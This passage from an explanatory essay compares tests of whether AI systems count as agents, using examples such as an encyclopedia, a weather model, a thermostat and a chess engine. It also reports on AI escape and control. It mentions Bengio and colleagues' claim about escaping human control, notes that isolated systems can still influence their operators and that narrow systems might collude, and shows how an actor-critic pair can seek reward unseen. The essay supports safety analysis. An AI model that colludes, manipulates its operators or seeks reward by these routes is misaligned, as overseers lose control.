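Whether a predictor counts as an agent depends on what its training responds to. In the bank example, developers who keep whichever version has the better track record would choose a different version if savers began to react differently to its forecasts. The predictor and its selection process would together count as an agent that influences bank runs. Consequence-invariant training would produce the same predictor however savers reacted, because the effects of its published answers never reach the training process, so this predictor would not pass a test for trying to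 cause runs. If a scaffold then uses the predictor to choose the less harmful forecast, the whole system adapts to the effects of forecasts and counts as an agent.

Even a system that only predicts could count as an agent with the goal of being accurate. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common reinforcement learning design in which a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" takes the action with the highest prediction. Their algorithm classifies both parts as agents, the critic because training adapts its predictions to match the actual rewards. By the same reasoning, a weather model and its training process form an agent whose only goal is to match the weather records. This is a much weaker kind of agency than that of a system that tries to change the weather.

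The critic also shows how one part of a system can look harmless when the whole system is not. According to Kenton and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that one could reasonably draw a diagram of the system with the critic as its only agent. Anyone analysing that diagram would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence its reward. The actor's only goal is to follow the critic's advice and the critic's only goal is to be accurate, but together they seek reward.

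Learned knowledge can create a similar problem. Some researchers have proposed that a video recommender should aim for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks, so that it has no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this works depends on where the model came from. If developers fitted it to records of how people react to recommendations, a change in those reactions would change the model and therefore the recommendations. The system would then be adapting, through the model, to how it influences people.

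### Looking for the parts

Another approach is to list the parts an agent needs and check a system for each one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists three pillars of agency. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. Intelligence includes knowledge and the ability to learn and reason with it.

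They regard each pillar as a matter of degree, and argue that an AI system needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one would prevent most of this risk. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be very intelligent but has no way to act on the world. On this view, the pillars combine more like numbers being multiplied than added. A system with no goal-directedness has no agency, however much it knows, but if the other two pillars are already in place, more knowledge makes the system more of an agent.

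An encyclopedia has knowledge but no goals and no ability to act. A chess engine is goal-directed because it selects moves to win, though its knowledge and actions are limited to chess. Bengio and colleagues argue that a pre-trained model becomes goal-directed only through post-training or a scaffold.

The weather model has no preference if it is trained to give accurate probabilities. Bengio and colleagues do attribute a preference to a classifier whose training artificially counts one category twice as heavily as another. Suppose developers counted storms twice in this way, because missing one is so costly. Under the logarithmic score, the model would do best to report

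(2 × 0.30) / (2 × 0.30 + 0.70) = 0.46

when the true probability of a storm was 30%. The exaggeration reflects a choice by the developers, so "preference" is a reasonable word for it. But it is a preference about which errors to make. The model doesn't try to prevent storms, so it seems wrong to treat this as the same thing as preferring to win at chess.

The claim about removing a single pillar is plausible, but each pillar is hard to remove completely. An AI system with no internet access can still influence the people who operate it. Narrow systems, each with too little knowledge to be dangerous alone, might collude. A user can restore goal-directedness by adding a scaffold. Bengio and colleagues therefore aim both to remove goal-directedness from the Scientist AI and to restrict its affordances.

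Intelligence also combines understanding a situation with making plans, and a system can do one well without the other. A satellite navigation unit with an old map plans well from poor information, while an encyclopedia contains good information but makes no plans. Someone can even plan for a goal they don't have, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in so they can fit better locks. Skill at planning therefore doesn't prove that a system has a goal, although it makes the system more effective at pursuing any goal it does have.

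Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use a longer list of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation (which combines the first two by assigning expected values to possible actions), decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They consider a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and responds to dust to be a real agent, but one with a low profile across these capacities. They note that people do not usually call AlphaFold an agent. It is an impressive store of knowledge, but it only predicts protein structures. Chai and Railton don't give a score at which agency begins, and they doubt that a single scale would be useful. They therefore don't have to decide whether the thermostat is an agent, but an auditor who needs a yes or no would have to choose the cut-off.

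### Criteria based on a world model

*Active Inference* gives knowledge a larger role in its three criteria for agency. An agent's actions must be intentional, meaning that they come from its own beliefs and desires. They must also be rational, here meaning that they follow from its understanding of the world. An observer must be able to explain them by those beliefs, desires and understanding. Someone who turns on a light to reach the fridge, because they are hungry and believe the fridge is in the kitchen, meets all three. These criteria depend on a world model, so a system without one could not qualify.

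The chess engine does fairly well, since it represents the board, prefers to win and searches in a way a programmer can trace. The weather model has something like beliefs but no desires. The thermostat has a set temperature but nothing that predicts what heating will do. The travel assistant is hard to classify because researchers can only partly trace its choices to its internal states. It seems odd that better tools for inspecting it should make it more of an agent.

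A different problem with the rationality criterion is that it can fail to rule out any system. According to *Active Inference*, an active inference agent is always rational given its model, so any strange behaviour is due to its beliefs, preferences or assumptions. An observer who reasons this way about other systems can explain any behaviour as rational by attributing strange enough beliefs.

The paper also proposes a measurement called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about what it expects to observe afterwards:

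empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(action; expected observation)

A thermostat that could predict and sense the difference between a heated and an unheated room would have one bit of empowerment, because its two actions have distinguishable results. A chess engine choosing its first move has 20 legal options, so if it could see which one it had played, it would have log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. An agent whose model predicted the same observation after every action would have zero, so knowledge matters. But the agent's goal makes no difference, because the formula takes a maximum over all ways of choosing actions. A program that picked legal moves at random would have the same empowerment on its first move as the world's best engine.

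*Agentic Cognitive Depth* focuses on whether an agent uses what it has stored. A record counts as part of the agent's world model only if the agent can use it to choose, check or revise later actions. To test this, an evaluator disturbs a task, for example by giving the travel assistant a fact that contradicts an earlier one, or by making its booking tool return different kinds of error. If the tool reports a spelling mistake in a station name, the assistant should correct it, and if the tool reports that the train is full, it should find another train. An assistant that repeats the same command in both cases scores poorly, however much it has stored about railways. These tests would expose a knowing-doing gap in a system that someone already treats as an agent. They are less suited to deciding whether a system is an agent, and a program that only summarises a document could reasonably get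 a low score.

### Tests from living systems

Some researchers begin with organisms, which must act to stay alive. In 2018 the physicists Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a way to separate the information that helps a system persist from everything else it happens to carry. They define viability as how well the system keeps itself in an orderly, low-entropy state. They then compare what happens normally with what would happen if an experimenter scrambled the correlations between the system and its surroundings:

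value of the information = viability with the real correlations − viability with scrambled correlations

A bacterium can swim towards sugar because its internal chemistry varies with the sugar around it. If someone scrambled that relationship, the bacterium would swim the wrong way and might starve, so the information has value to the bacterium. An encyclopedia would last just as long on a shelf if all its population figures were shuffled, so by this measure its millions of facts have no value to it.

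That result can change with the time span. Over several decades, librarians would probably throw away the shuffled encyclopedia and keep the accurate one, so accuracy would help it survive. Accuracy would also help a language model survive if its developers would delete it for performing badly. The measure also conflicts with ordinary ideas about agency when an agent sacrifices itself. A honeybee that stings a bear to defend the hive usually dies, so what it knew about the bear had negative value for the bee, though it may have had positive value for the hive.

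The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed an influential definition from the same tradition in 2009. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) summarises it as requiring a system to define its own individuality, be a source of activity in its environment, and regulate that activity according to norms. A bacterium meets all three conditions because it builds the membrane that separates it from the water, moves itself, and does well or badly by the standard of staying alive. The thermostat fails because a manufacturer set its boundaries and a householder chose the temperature. None of the six cases clearly passes.

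Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, draw a similar conclusion about language models. They reserve the word "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which so far means organisms. They call language models with tools merely "agentic", meaning that these systems give an impression of agency, which they describe as a facade. They also report critics' arguments that such systems have no goals independent of their prompts, and warn that broader definitions count thermostats and even soap bubbles as agents.

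The argument about prompts is too strong for post-trained models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions favoured coin tosses that led to tasks it preferred, and the prompt had not supplied those preferences. Gardner and Baulin have a stronger case that no current language model maintains itself as an organism does, but self-maintenance is a poor guide to what a system will do. A travel assistant that buys the wrong tickets spends the customer's money whether or not it made its own hardware. Self-maintenance also does not require much knowledge, since a bacterium maintains itself with far less than a language model has.

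### Agency relative to a frame

There may be no neutral answer to whether a system is an agent, because so many of these results depend on the observer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency must be relative to a frame of reference. They start from a four-condition version of Barandiaran's definition and argue that each condition requires a choice that the system itself does not settle.

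Whether a system counts as an agent depends on three choices. The first is where to draw the system's boundary. A travel assistant might be the model alone or the model together with its scaffold, and only the model with its scaffold can buy a ticket. The second is whether the system is the source of its actions. Kenton and colleagues' test gives an answer once someone has chosen the variables, but they point out that different variables can give a different answer. The third is which goals count as meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. No behaviour can rule out complete indifference either, because every action is equally good for a system that values all outcomes the same.

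The last choice is whether adapting requires a change in a system's rule or only in its output. The thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule never does. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) adopts the stricter standard. It requires a system to transform its input irreversibly and to be able to change that transformation over time. The thermostat meets the first requirement because it loses information when it turns a temperature into "on" or "off", but it fails the second because it always does this in the same way. The paper presents this standard as necessary for agency and leaves open whether it is sufficient.

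Abel and colleagues make a good case, though not a formal proof, that these choices are unavoidable, but that doesn't make every choice equally good. Speed is also relative to a frame, yet two observers who agree on a frame can measure it and get the same result. Likewise, two auditors who agree to study the travel assistant with its scaffold, and to ask whether it adapts in order to get tickets, should reach the same conclusion. They can choose the frame based on what they are worried about. If the danger is unauthorised spending, the boundary should include the software that can spend money. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles should guide the choice of frame.

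The tests based on behaviour give no direct weight to stored knowledge. A lookup table that produced the same moves as the chess engine would get the same score, even though it predicted nothing. The other tests give knowledge some weight, but usually only if it contributes to action or survival. The table shows the result of each test for the six cases under the most natural frame.

| Test | Encyclopedia | Weather model | Pre-trained model | Travel assistant | Thermostat | Chess engine | Weight given to knowledge |
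|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | No | Unclear | Depends on the text | Yes | Borderline | Yes | None directly |
| Goal-directedness score (MacDermott and colleagues) | Zero | Zero towards the weather, high towards accuracy | Depends on the target | High towards tickets | High towards room temperature | High towards winning | None directly |
| Adapts to new effects of its actions (Kenton and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes, if told | No | Yes, if someone updates its rules | Knowledge of its actions' effects |
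| Same test, with the creation process | Yes, through its editors | Yes, towards accuracy | Yes, towards accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | As above, but the designers may have the knowledge |
| Three pillars (Bengio and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes | Barely | Yes, within chess | Part of one pillar |
| Intentional, rational and explainable (*Active Inference*) | No | No | No | Partly | No | Mostly | Essential |
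| Information needed to persist (Kolchinsky and Wolpert) | None, unless owners discard inaccurate copies | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Only what helps the system persist |
| Individuality, activity and norms (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | No | No | None directly |
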